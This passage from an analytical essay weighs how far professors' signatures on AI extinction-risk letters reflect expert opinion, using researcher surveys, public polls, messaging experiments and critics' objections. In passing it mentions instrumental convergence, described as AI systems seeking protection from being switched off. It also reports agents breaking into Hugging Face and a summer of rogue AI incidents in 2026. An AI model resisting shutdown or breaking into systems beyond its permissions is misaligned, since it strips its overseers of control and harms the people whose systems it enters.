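The British Computer Society, a professional body for computing, published a more direct challenge in July 2023. Its letter called AI a force for good, not an existential threat. More than 1,370 people signed it, from business, public bodies and think tanks as well as universities. Rashik Parmar, the society's chief executive, said the letter showed the British technology community did not believe in the "nightmare scenario" of evil robot overlords.

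Parmar's conclusion has the same weakness as the corresponding claim about the extinction statement. The society's letter had more than three times as many names as the extinction statement did at its release, but the Center for AI Safety published only the names of people it considered notable, while the society could appeal to tens of thousands of members. The society's signers also endorsed British leadership on professional standards and international regulation, and someone who cared mainly about those could have signed without a firm opinion on extinction.

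The 2023 warnings did not represent a consensus among computer scientists, because many of them signed counter-letters that objected to the warnings or offered something milder.

### Why names can't measure opinion

A list of signatories doesn't show what share of a field agrees with a statement. In 2023 Grace, Stewart and colleagues found just over 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues. The extinction statement had 161 "AI scientists" when it came out, equal to less than 1 per cent of that number. An organiser could have collected those 161 names whether 5 per cent of the researchers agreed with the statement (about 1,000 people) or 60 per cent did (about 12,000).

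In a survey, at least, everyone in a defined group gets the same question. The worst problems with surveys are low response rates and ambiguous questions.

### A survey of AAAI fellows in 2016

Between the first two documents, Etzioni tried to measure expert opinion by surveying AAAI's 193 fellows, senior researchers honoured with that title. *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI Is a Threat to Humanity* (2016) reports the results. He gave the fellows Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when they thought people would achieve it. Of the 80 who replied (41 per cent), none chose the next ten years, 7.5 per cent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent chose more than 25 years and 25 per cent chose never.

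Etzioni added the last two groups together and concluded that 92.5 per cent thought superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon. He could equally have added the first three and concluded that three-quarters of the fellows expected it eventually. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that a risk more than 25 years away can still be worth worrying about. This was a strong point, because Etzioni had asked the fellows about dates and not about danger, so his evidence didn't support the claim in his title.

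The survey helps explain the 2015 letter. Etzioni had signed it, and a fellow who expected superintelligence in 2060 could comfortably have signed it too.

### *Thousands of AI Authors*

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the largest survey to ask directly about extinction. Grace, Stewart and colleagues conducted it in autumn 2023, a few months after the extinction statement, and received 2,778 responses, or 15 per cent of the researchers whose email addresses worked.

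The researchers put the question about extinction in three ways and gave each version to a different group of respondents.

| Probability that respondents estimated | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes such an outcome | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause such an outcome within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

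The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents put at least a 10 per cent chance on an outcome as bad as extinction. But about 68 per cent thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones.

The figures in the first two rows can't both be right. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction from that cause can't be more likely than extinction from AI overall. The most likely explanation is that mentioning a specific cause made the danger easier to imagine. Carefully worked-out estimates would be less open to this effect, so many of these percentages were probably rough guesses made on the spot.

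Non-response is the other difficulty. The researchers gave few hints of the survey's subject in their invitations, so people worried about AI had no special reason to take part, but the researchers could not rule out some bias. Suppose that 38 per cent of those who replied saw at least a 10 per cent chance of disaster, compared with 19 per cent of those who did not reply. The share of the whole group would then be about 22 per cent. Worried researchers would be a minority, but a much larger one than LeCun's remark about face palming suggests.

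Grace is not neutral either. She signed both the 2015 letter and the extinction statement, and she previously worked for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. But the survey's exact questions are public, so readers can check them for slanted wording, and some of its results don't help her cause, such as respondents' median date of 2116 for full automation of all human jobs.

### Newer surveys

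Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 experts is much smaller, but it helps explain why experts disagreed. Respondents broadly held one of two views, that AI is a tool people can control or that it is an agent they might not be able to control. Only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would seek similar things along the way, such as resources and protection from being switched off. The 2015 research priorities paper used this idea in its discussion of control. Experts who were less familiar with such concepts tended to be less worried.

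This could mean that learning the arguments makes people worry, or that worried people seek out the arguments. Someone can also know an argument well and reject it, as LeCun does, so the result is not much evidence that the sceptics are wrong. It does suggest that some of the disagreement comes from researchers who have never looked closely at the long-term risks of machine learning, which expertise in the field does not automatically cover.

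The *AAAI 2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research* (2025), led by Rossi, reported a survey of 475 respondents, about two-thirds of them from universities. Some 77 per cent put designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing human-level AI directly. But 70 per cent opposed halting research aimed at human-level AI until people could fully control it.

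The second result is the closest available measure of AI researchers' support for a pause, and it suggests that most would have opposed the pause letter's proposal. The comparison is inexact because a six-month pause is a much smaller sacrifice than an indefinite halt to a whole line of research. Some of the 70 per cent might have accepted a six-month pause.

The Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) measured general attitudes to AI, though it did not focus on extinction. In the second half of 2024, Pew surveyed 1,013 experts in the United States, whom it found through AI conferences. Forty-seven per cent were more excited than concerned about AI's growing place in daily life, and 15 per cent were more concerned than excited. Among the American public, 51 per cent were more concerned than excited.

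These results are more consistent with each other than the competing letters suggest. Most researchers seem to be optimistic about AI, see a small but real chance of catastrophe, and want more attention to safety without stopping development. In the 2023 survey, 70 per cent wanted safety research to be given higher priority, so the professors who signed the 2015 letter were close to the middle of their field. The content of the extinction statement was also acceptable to many researchers, since a 5 per cent chance of extinction or a similar catastrophe would easily justify some effort to reduce it. But people who publicly put the risk of extinction from AI alongside nuclear war were probably more worried than most of their colleagues, and the signers who actually wanted a pause were in a minority.

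All of these surveys predate 2026. AI has improved a great deal since the respondents answered, and their opinions may have changed again, as Hinton's and Bengio's did.

### Where the academic signers went next

Some of the 2023 signers soon began writing joint statements with Chinese scientists. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists the signers of three statements from meetings in Oxford, Beijing and Venice in 2023 and 2024. Bengio and Ya-Qin Zhang signed all three, and Hinton signed the last two. In Beijing the scientists proposed specific red lines, such as that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, or help people make weapons of mass destruction. These red lines were closer to the biologists' 1974 list of forbidden experiments than anything in the four earlier documents.

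The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* took the same idea to governments in September 2025, during the United Nations General Assembly. More than 200 prominent people, including Hinton and Bengio, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do and how to enforce those limits. The three organisations behind the call included the research centre Russell had founded at Berkeley and The Future Society, whose founder had signed the extinction statement.

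In October 2025 Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Tegmark signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's website dates the statement a month too early. It now lists 134,015 signatures, more than four times as many as the 2023 letter requesting a six-month pause. Hinton had refused to sign that much milder letter, partly because China would not take part in a pause. A prohibition that covered every country would meet that objection, but it would be far harder to negotiate.

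The same few professors are prominent in all of these efforts. Their later signatures show that they meant what they signed in 2023, and that some of them wanted stronger measures as AI improved. But repeated signatures from the same person, such as Bengio, add no new evidence about what the rest of the field thinks.

In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, November 2026) listed Tegmark, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker among the signers. Some other signers were accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster, so signing the statement does not show that someone fears extinction. Six of Anthropic's founders had signed the Center's extinction statement three and a half years earlier.

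## What did the professors' names add?

A professor's signature can give readers a reason to believe a warning and can also help the warning change what people do. Either effect can happen without the other. For example, a prime minister might quote a list of signatories that is poor evidence of expert opinion, while nobody reads a much better one.

### Signatures as testimony

Most people cannot work out for themselves whether advanced AI might cause a catastrophe, so they have to treat a signature as testimony, as a patient takes a doctor's word that a lump needs a biopsy. But AI experts disagree with one another. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how an outsider could reasonably choose between experts who disagree. He suggested comparing the arguments on each side, the number of experts who agree with each, their credentials, their interests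 and biases, and their past records.

A list of signatories shows how many people signed and what their credentials are, but readers have to look up their track records, and nobody has a record of correctly predicting human extinction. Hinton and Bengio do have an excellent record on a related subject, because they kept working on neural networks when many colleagues had given up. But Hinton also said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because neural networks would do better within five years, or perhaps ten, and hospitals still employ radiologists. Being right about what a technique will learn to do doesn't make someone right about how institutions will use it, and a forecast of extinction depends on both.

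The number of names matters more if the signers formed their opinions independently. Suppose an expert has a 60 per cent chance of being worried if the danger is real and a 30 per cent chance if it isn't. Learning that one expert is worried then doubles the odds that the danger is real. Learning that ten are worried multiplies the odds by 2 to the power of 10, or about 1,000, if each made up their mind separately. But if nine of them would have followed the first whether or not the danger was real, the odds only double.

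Goldman made the same point about a guru whose disciples believe whatever the guru believes. Jennifer Lackey, another philosopher, objected in *Disagreement and Belief Dependence* (2013) that real people who defer to an expert usually choose whom to trust and keep checking that the trust makes sense. A computer scientist at Toronto who has worked near Hinton for years has had a good chance to notice if he talks nonsense, so her signature adds some evidence even if she signed because he did, though less than if she had never met him. Even experts who have never met may have read the same papers and tried the same chatbot, so the multiplier for ten names is probably far below 1,000.

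The calculation also leaves out experts who aren't worried, and a list of signatories doesn't show them either. On the same assumptions, each unworried expert multiplies the odds by 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. Ten worried and ten unworried experts together raise the odds less than fourfold.

How much a signature reveals about the signer's views also depends on the strength of the text. Nearly any AI researcher could have signed the 2015 letter. Suppose 95 per cent of researchers who feared extinction would have signed it, and 90 per cent of those who didn't. A signature would then multiply the odds that the signer feared extinction by only 1.06. For the extinction statement, the figures might be 60 per cent and 5 per cent, which would multiply the odds by 12. These numbers are invented, but with any plausible ones, signing the extinction statement would still be the stronger evidence.

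Some signers did more than sign. Hinton left his job at Google to speak freely, and Bengio moved his own research towards safety. These were bigger sacrifices than signing, so they are better evidence that the two men meant what they signed. They don't show that the men were right, since people have also made large sacrifices for mistaken beliefs.

Some names were also much more informative than others. Everyone who followed the subject already knew what Eliezer Yudkowsky thought, so they learned nothing from his signature. Hinton's and Bengio's change of mind is probably the best evidence on the list, but readers could have learned of it from an interview.

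### One hundred signatures from 1,000 invitations

Consider a hypothetical organiser who invites 1,000 professors to sign a warning and gets 100 signatures. If everyone who signs agrees with the text, the number of signatures is

invitations × share who agree × share of those who sign.

Very different states of opinion produce the same list.

| Share who agree | Number who agree | Share of them who sign | Signatures |
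|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 100% | 100 |
| 20% | 200 | 50% | 100 |
| 50% | 500 | 20% | 100 |
| 90% | 900 | 11% | 100 |

A reader who sees the 100 names can't tell which row is true. If every signer agrees, the minimum level of agreement among the professors is 10 per cent. It falls to 8 per cent if 20 of the signers resembled Bruce Schneier, who signed the extinction statement without accepting its obvious reading. Agreement could be as high as 100 per cent, because professors who agree may dislike petitions, distrust the organiser or never open the email.

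Readers of a real list usually don't know the number of invitations either. If the 100 names came from 200 invitations, at least half of the invited professors agreed, but if they came from 10,000, at least 1 per cent did.

The hypothetical organiser could learn much more with an afternoon on the telephone. Suppose she picks 50 of the 900 silent professors at random, gets an answer from all of them and finds that 20 agree with the text. That is 40 per cent, which suggests that about 360 of the 900 agree. With the 100 signers, the total is 460, or 46 per cent. A sample of 50 is small, so the true figure could easily be anywhere from about 34 to 58 per cent, but that is a great improvement on "somewhere between 10 and 100". Surveys of researchers do this job more directly. One of more than 4,000 AI researchers found little sign that extinction was their main worry, according to Karanam, in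 *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*

The worried professors' share of the field matters more for some decisions than for others. If a tenth of the engineers who examined a bridge thought it might collapse, the owner should pay for another inspection without waiting for a majority. Demolishing the bridge would need better evidence. Similarly, concern from a minority of credible experts is enough to justify the research that the 2015 letter recommended. It is probably also enough to justify the extinction statement's "global priority", if that means a serious effort to study and reduce the risk. It gives much less support to a moratorium.

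### Did the public agree with the professors?

Most Americans agreed with the extinction statement. Rethink Priorities, a research group, showed the Center for AI Safety's sentence to 2,407 adults on 2 and 3 June 2023, three days after its release. Jamie Elsey and David Moss, who ran the poll, adjusted the answers to match the US population and estimated that 59 per cent agreed, 26 per cent disagreed and 12 per cent were neutral. Half of Americans put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 15 per cent or more, although the most common answer was around 1 per cent.

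*Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, a later study by Rethink Priorities, found that many of those who disagreed thought other threats were more imminent, and that 23.4 per cent rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan had raised a similar objection to the statement's priorities.

The poll had no comparison group, so it can't show that the signers' names persuaded anyone, but a survey from April offers a rough comparison. *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) estimated that 72 per cent of adults worried only a little or not at all about AI in their daily lives. In June the figure was 68 per cent. A randomly chosen person from June had a 52 per cent chance of being more worried than one from April, where 50 per cent would mean no change. In the seven weeks between the surveys, Hinton left Google and hundreds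 of experts warned of extinction. Three days gave the statement little time to sink in, but worry had barely risen even though the poll was taken at the peak of the news coverage.

There was also little disagreement left to overcome. In November 2022, before the 2023 warnings, 82 per cent of Americans supported government regulation of AI, according to a Harris-MITRE poll cited by Elsey and Moss. According to GovAI's *Increasing consensus AI requires careful management*, 92 per cent of people surveyed in 2023 agreed that AI needs careful management, an increase of almost four percentage points in six years. Signatures could hardly have added many people to a majority that large, and could only have made existing supporters care more.

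There was also no large group of citizens who secretly feared AI and were waiting for permission to say so, although the Center for AI Safety believed there was one among researchers. In April about 9 per cent of adults thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause extinction within ten years. When Elsey and Moss asked people to guess this figure, the median guess was 13 per cent.

### Experiments on who gives the warning

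A better way to measure the effect of names is to show some people a proposal with its supporters' names and others the same proposal without the names. YouGov came close to this in April 2023, when it asked 1,000 American citizens about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development and randomly gave each person one of three wordings.

| Wording | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| The pause alone | 57% | 22% |
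| With the 1,000 "technology leaders" who signed the pause letter, and their fears | 61% | 19% |
| With the signers, their fears and the critics' reply | 60% | 20% |

Mentioning the signers and their fears raised support by four points. If each wording went to about 333 people, the margin of error on that difference is roughly 7.5 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from a small loss to a gain of 11 points. YouGov concluded that wording made little difference. A few days earlier, it had used the second wording in a separate poll of 20,810 adults and found 69 per cent in favour. Changing the sample and the surrounding questions seems to have mattered more than mentioning a thousand signatories.

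The experiment tested "technology leaders", a phrase that would make most people think of Elon Musk before any professor. It also mentioned the signers and their reasons together, so even a large effect would have been hard to attribute to one or the other.

Another study did use professors. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to raise awareness of existential risks, described it on the EA Forum. In April 2023 the nonprofit recruited 350 Americans, showed each group of 50 a different news item about AI, and questioned them before and after.

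| News item | Rise in average estimated chance of extinction | Rise in average concern, on a scale of 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| *Time*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky | 11 points | 1.3 |
| CNN, with Stuart Russell | 9 points | 1.5 |
| CNBC, with Gary Marcus | 9 points | 1.3 |
| *The Economist*, on stopping AI "going rogue" | About 8 points | 1.5 |
| Fox News video on the White House's response | About 8 points | 0.7 |
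| *Time*, by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy | About 4 points | 1.3 |
| Fox News article about Geoffrey Hinton | About 4 points | 0.9 |

Items that featured a professor did not obviously raise the estimated chance of extinction more than the others did. The four that featured one raised it by an average of 6.5 points, compared with 9 for the other three. The biggest rise came from Yudkowsky, who has no university post, and one of the smallest came from an article about Hinton, the most eminent scientist in the group.

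The Observatory thought that trust in the news outlet explained more. Over 80 per cent of participants had some trust in CNN, CNBC, *Time* or *The Economist*, compared with 55 and 62 per cent for the two Fox items. This may be right, but the items also differed in length, format and argument. With only 50 people in each group, many of the differences could be due to chance. People who have just watched a frightening video may also report more concern because they can guess what the researchers are looking for.

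Severin Field used a similar design with AI experts in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Each expert read a randomly chosen passage by Russell, by the technologist Bill Joy, by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner or from WIRED. The passages again differed in both author and argument, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of Russell's reputation.

A controlled test would show everyone the 22-word extinction statement and vary only the signatories listed. One group would see no names, the second professors, the third chief executives, and the fourth both. Detecting a difference of five percentage points with reasonable confidence would take about 1,500 people per group, or 6,000 in all, which a polling company could easily survey.

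There is some reason to expect professors to do better than executives in such a test. DailyAI's *The public would prefer slower AI development, poll reveals* (2023) reports that 82 per cent of Americans in an August 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute did not trust technology executives to regulate AI. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, a summary of an Oxford master's dissertation based on 1,200 Americans, identifies fear and the credibility of the message as the keys to raising people's sense of risk.

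However, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* reports that a national sample of Americans viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general. The main reason was a belief that AI science was causing unintended consequences. An AI professor who warns about those consequences confirms what many people already suspect. That might make the warning more believable, or it might make people wonder why the professor helped build the technology.

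### Agreement and action

Agreeing with a warning takes much less effort than writing to a politician about it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which messages about AI would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. They wrote 18 messages, three each on jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. They then surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time.

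Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk scored lowest overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, but it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Among the messages about jobs and children, those that described a concrete risk did better than those that appealed to consensus. This last result counts against open letters, since a long list of signatories is an appeal to consensus.

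Trippenbach and colleagues explain the result with three habits of mind: people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to engage with anything unlike their own experience. They call the extinction statement the most successful effort so far at getting attention for the risks of AI, but note that internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low after it. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on young people who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots.

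Because people had to choose between messages, the scores show only how persuasive each message was relative to the others. Existential risk could come last and still persuade many people. The survey also measured what people found compelling, without requiring them to contact anybody. The organisers of the extinction statement were mainly trying to reach other experts and policymakers, who may respond to a list of eminent names when the public doesn't.

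Later tests suggest that campaigners can use more than one theme. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (Engagious, 2026) reports on focus groups held in July and August 2026, in which conservative and liberal men and women used dials to record their reactions to messages. The story that worked with all of them began with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved on to the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face that summer, and only then turned to future catastrophe.

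Warnings of catastrophe don't seem to crowd out concern about present problems. DIZH, a research initiative of Zurich's universities, summarises three experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi with over 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who had just seen dramatic warnings were still highly concerned about the harms AI was already causing.

A long explanation can change minds more than a sentence and a list of names. Kestin and Soares (2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*) surveyed 89 people before and after a talk and debate at Harvard about a book Soares had co-written on the dangers of superintelligence. Afterwards, 96 per cent agreed that reducing existential risk from AI should be a global priority, and the median estimate of the risk if development continued unimpeded was 70 per cent. People who choose to attend such an event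 are very unlike the general public, so the 96 per cent is not comparable with Rethink Priorities' 59 per cent. Among people who knew little about the subject, 60 per cent raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it, while among self-described experts, none raised it and 20 per cent lowered it.

Awareness of the risk has grown most since the letters. The Existential Risk Observatory regularly asks about 300 Americans to list three events that could cause human extinction within a century, without mentioning AI. The share who listed AI was 7 per cent in December 2022, 12 per cent in April 2023, 15 per cent in April 2024, 24 per cent in December 2025 and 34 per cent in 2026, according to the Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*. The extinction statement came out between the April 2023 and April 2024 surveys, when the share rose by three points, which is within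 the margin of error. The Observatory calls its method rough, and attributes the latest rise to more capable AI and a summer of rogue AI incidents. These developments seem to have raised awareness more than the signatories' names did.

### What governments did with the letters in 2023

The names were more useful to politicians, who needed someone to quote. Some politicians also signed. CryptoCraft's *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI* lists Ted Lieu, a California congressman, and Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia, among the signatories of the extinction statement.

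In April, twelve Members of the European Parliament (2023) working on the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, replied to the pause letter with their own. They rejected some of the pause letter's "more alarmist statements" but agreed with its "core message" that powerful AI needed political attention, according to Fox News' *EU seeks AI regulation*. They promised to write rules into the Act for foundation models, large general-purpose systems such as GPT-4. They also asked Joe Biden and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, to call a global summit.

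This is the clearest case of legislators responding to one of the four documents, but the members gave another reason for their change of plan. They wrote that "widespread public access to powerful AI" and its rapid improvement had prompted them "to pause and reflect on our work", as quoted in The Next Web's *EU lawmakers fear AI moving too fast, call for global oversight*. European governments had also added general-purpose AI to their own draft of the Act in December 2022, before the pause letter, so the letter may have led the members to act sooner but didn't give them the idea.

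Many newspapers carried Reuters reports, which described the signers in two ways. The story in The Express Tribune described them as Musk and "more than 1,000 technology figures", so readers would not have learned from it that any professors had signed. In a shorter item, Khushi called them "academics, experts and business leaders including Elon Musk".

US senators heard from some of the academic signatories. Gary Marcus testified to a Senate subcommittee in May, alongside Sam Altman and an IBM executive. Bengio and Russell did so in July, alongside Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Testimony is much better evidence than a signature, because witnesses have to give their reasons and answer questions. But Bengio had won the Turing Award and Russell had co-written the standard AI textbook, so they were obvious people to invite and might well have testified even if they had never signed anything.

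Von der Leyen made the most prominent use of the extinction statement. In her State of the Union address in September 2023, she read the whole sentence to the European Parliament (von der Leyen, 2023). She attributed it to "hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts" (ANSA, 2023), then proposed a global panel on AI modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments. Such a panel would properly review the evidence, replacing lists of names.

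In its report on the speech, The Peninsula, a newspaper in Qatar, shortened the experts' warning to "AI should be a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks". This left out the words about reducing the risk of extinction, so readers could mistake the warning for a call to invest in AI.

Rishi Sunak's government announced in June, about a week after the extinction statement, that Britain would host a summit on AI safety. Sunak read out the statement in a speech on 26 October, and added that people did not need to lose sleep over the risk. The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The 28 countries that attended and the European Union signed a declaration that said AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but did not mention extinction.

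The leaders at Bletchley knew that experts disagreed. Von der Leyen told the summit that she couldn't tell when machines would be able to reason, since some people expected it within five years and others disagreed (*Remarks of President von der Leyen*, 2023). Governments there backed an international report on the science of AI safety, led by Bengio, a leading signatory. The role gave him far more influence than his signature had, but it also required him to represent colleagues who disagreed with him.

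### Why the professors' share is hard to isolate

*Effective AI Outreach*, a proposal by an advocate of public campaigns on AI risk, credits the pause letter with helping to bring about the Bletchley summit and Biden's executive order on AI. The order of events fits this claim, but it fits several others equally well. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, so ministers could already try the technology themselves when the letters appeared. This would have given a government reasons to hold a summit even if it had never heard of Bengio.

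The professors also always signed alongside non-academics. Musk was the public face of the pause letter, and the chief executives of three leading AI companies were near the top of the extinction statement's list of signatories. Popular Science introduced the statement's supporters as Hinton, Altman and Microsoft's chief technology officer.

The same problem affects the earlier letters. *The role of experts in the public perception of risk* (Neri and Cozman, 2020) studied Twitter data from 2007 to 2018. It found that people began to associate AI with existential risk after the fourth quarter of 2014, because of public statements by experts rather than any actual disaster. The timing fits the 2015 letter, but it also fits the widely reported warnings that Hawking and Musk gave in the last months of 2014. Musk's gift after the 2015 letter is a rare case of someone publicly naming the professors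 as a reason for acting, but he was already worried before the letter.

It may not make sense to ask what share of a warning's effect came from the professors. Suppose that newspapers put a warning on the front page only if famous executives sign it, and that politicians who see it there quote it only if respected scientists sign it too. Removing either group would then stop politicians from quoting the warning, so each group is responsible for the whole effect and their shares add up to 200 per cent. If either group would have been enough by itself, removing only one would have changed nothing, and each share would be zero.

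Von der Leyen's speech is some evidence for the first of these possibilities. She mentioned developers first, but she could also describe the signers as academics and experts. A warning signed only by executives would have sounded like lobbying, and it would have been awkward for the head of the European Commission to read aloud while the Commission was negotiating a law to regulate their companies.

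Politicians don't respond only to experts, though. For *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), Schiff and Schiff emailed all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States about AI in late 2021. Some legislators received a story, such as that of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. Others received expert information and fact sheets, and a control group received only a description of the organisation. Schiff and Schiff counted who clicked on a link or signed up for a webinar. Stories raised engagement by 30 per cent over the control group, and expert information did no better than stories. The expert emails offered facts rather than famous names, and clicking a link doesn't show that a legislator would vote for a bill. Still, this was a randomised test on real legislators, which nobody could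 run on the letters of 2023.

Professors also influenced the debate in ways that had little to do with signing. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, found 74 opinion pieces about AI in leading Swedish newspapers between 2000 and October 2023. Academics wrote 31 of them and politicians wrote 14. The emphasis on short-term risks grew from 2022 onwards, so Swedish academics seem to have led the debate without making it about extinction. Sweden may be unusual, since Max Tegmark is Swedish and newspapers there treat him as a national expert. Professors also have an easier time being heard on opinion pages than in news coverage, which several studies have found tends to follow industry's lead, according to the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*.

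## On what grounds did critics discount the signatures?

Critics gave five main reasons for ignoring the warnings of 2023, however many professors had signed them. They said that some signers stood to gain from frightening people, that donors with a stake in the issue had paid for the campaigns, that many signers were experts in the wrong subject, and that some went on building the technology they warned about. They also argued that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing, which could be true even if every signer was honest.

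The complaints about motives and conduct can make a signature nearly worthless as evidence without making it evidence that AI is safe. If signing is good publicity, executives who don't fear extinction may sign about as readily as those who do, so readers would learn little from their names and would have to look at the arguments instead.

### Were the signers advertising AI?

Brian Merchant, a columnist for the *Los Angeles Times*, wrote that "AI doomsaying is absolutely everywhere right now" and that this suited OpenAI. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, which quotes Merchant, starts from Sam Altman's remark that a successful transition to superintelligence is perhaps the most important and scary project in history. It argues that customers who believe this will also believe that OpenAI's products are extraordinary, so "the paranoia is the marketing". Dylan Baker, an engineer at the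 Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), similarly told Popular Science that the extinction statement was "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm".

Talk of existential risk doesn't put all investors off. HeraldNet's *We should worry more about AI's creators than AI itself* reports that DeepMind co-founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke openly about the risk when they asked Peter Thiel and others for funding more than a decade ago, and they got the money. But they were therefore discussing the risk long before they had a chatbot to sell, so they can't have invented it for that purpose.

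Other critics thought that large AI companies wanted regulation that would hurt their rivals. Lazar and colleagues warned against people who want to profit from bringing fire "and be trusted as the firefighters". If a licence to train advanced models cost $10 million a year, a company with revenue of $10 billion would pay 0.1 per cent of it, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million would pay half. The large company could welcome the licence because it might put the start-up out of business.

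*How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) argued that executives talked about future dangers to make current ones, such as discrimination and deepfakes, seem smaller while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act. It contrasted this with the tobacco industry, which asked for more research whenever scientists found harm, and the nuclear industry, which always played down the risk of accidents. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) used the same contrast to argue the opposite. Because industries usually minimise the dangers of their products, it argued, an industry that exaggerated them would be acting strangely and risking stricter regulation.

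The tobacco comparison doesn't settle much, because AI companies have a reason to advertise danger that tobacco companies never had. An AI system that can find weaknesses in computer networks may be more useful as well as more dangerous, whereas a deadlier cigarette is not a better product. The response in Brussels gives Kayser-Bril less support, because the legislators who answered the pause letter promised additional rules for large models.

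The argument from interest does not appear to apply to most of the professors who signed the extinction statement. Professors made up two-thirds of the list at its release, although Gizmodo described the statement as the work of "a bunch of millionaires". At least eight professors who signed it declared a company post. Removing 30 to allow for undeclared posts would still leave more than 220 of the original 251 professors.

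Critics had some grounds to discount the signatures of professors with company posts, who tended to take the same side as their employers. Five professors with posts at Google DeepMind or Anthropic signed the extinction statement, as did the heads of both companies. Yann LeCun and Meta's other leaders had not signed when it came out. Loyalty could explain this pattern, but so could people's preference for working at companies they agree with. Academics listed only with universities were also divided. Andrew Barto signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement in 2023, while Thomas Dietterich rejected the pause letter, and employers' financial interests do not explain that difference.

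Professors can have other interests, such as fame. A *Wall Street Journal* column reprinted by To Vima argued that an AI expert who doesn't emphasise existential risk is "condemned to invisibility", and gave LeCun as an example. He is a weak example because he had won the Turing Award and held one of the most prominent jobs in AI. But if journalists do prefer experts who give frightening warnings, the public will hear too much from them, even if each expert is sincere.

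*Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), an essay that tries to reconcile the two sides, argues that well-meaning academics may unintentionally promote technology companies' interests when they talk about existential risk. It lists ways the companies benefit, including easier recruitment and more investment. This argument applies to every professor who signed, but it concerns only the consequences of their warnings, which could help companies and still be correct.

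The professors' later demands are hard to explain as attempts to help the industry. Signers of the 2025 statement asked governments to prohibit superintelligence, which several companies are trying to build. According to the Center for AI Safety, the signers included five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time.

Some opponents of the warnings had interests too. On the day the pause letter came out, Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation replied that fears about AI were "out of control" and that the signers had no evidence of an unprecedented existential risk. ITIF's *Elon Musk and Over 1,100 Others Say AI Race Is 'Dangerous'* identifies Castro's organisation as an industry group whose backers included Google. Nick Clegg, a Meta executive, was another prominent sceptic. On the other side, one of Swoboda's co-authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute.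 Anyone who discounts people with interests has to do so on both sides, which leaves mostly academics who disagree with each other.

### Did the sponsors' money and philosophy matter?

Elon Musk had signed the pause letter and given money to the institute that published it, so critics suspected the institute of serving its donors. Reuters at first called the Musk Foundation the institute's primary donor, then corrected this to "a major donor". PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* gives the amount for 2021 as €3,531,696, or about $4.2 million, and calls the foundation the largest "listed" donor. That list must have left out Vitalik Buterin, whose gift the same year was worth nearly 160 times as much. The foundation's 2021 gift and the $10 million Musk gave in 2015 together come to about 2 per cent of Buterin's gift.

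Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* noted that Musk was an external adviser to the Future of Life Institute. The institute's ban on donations from AI companies now explicitly covers Musk's SpaceXAI.

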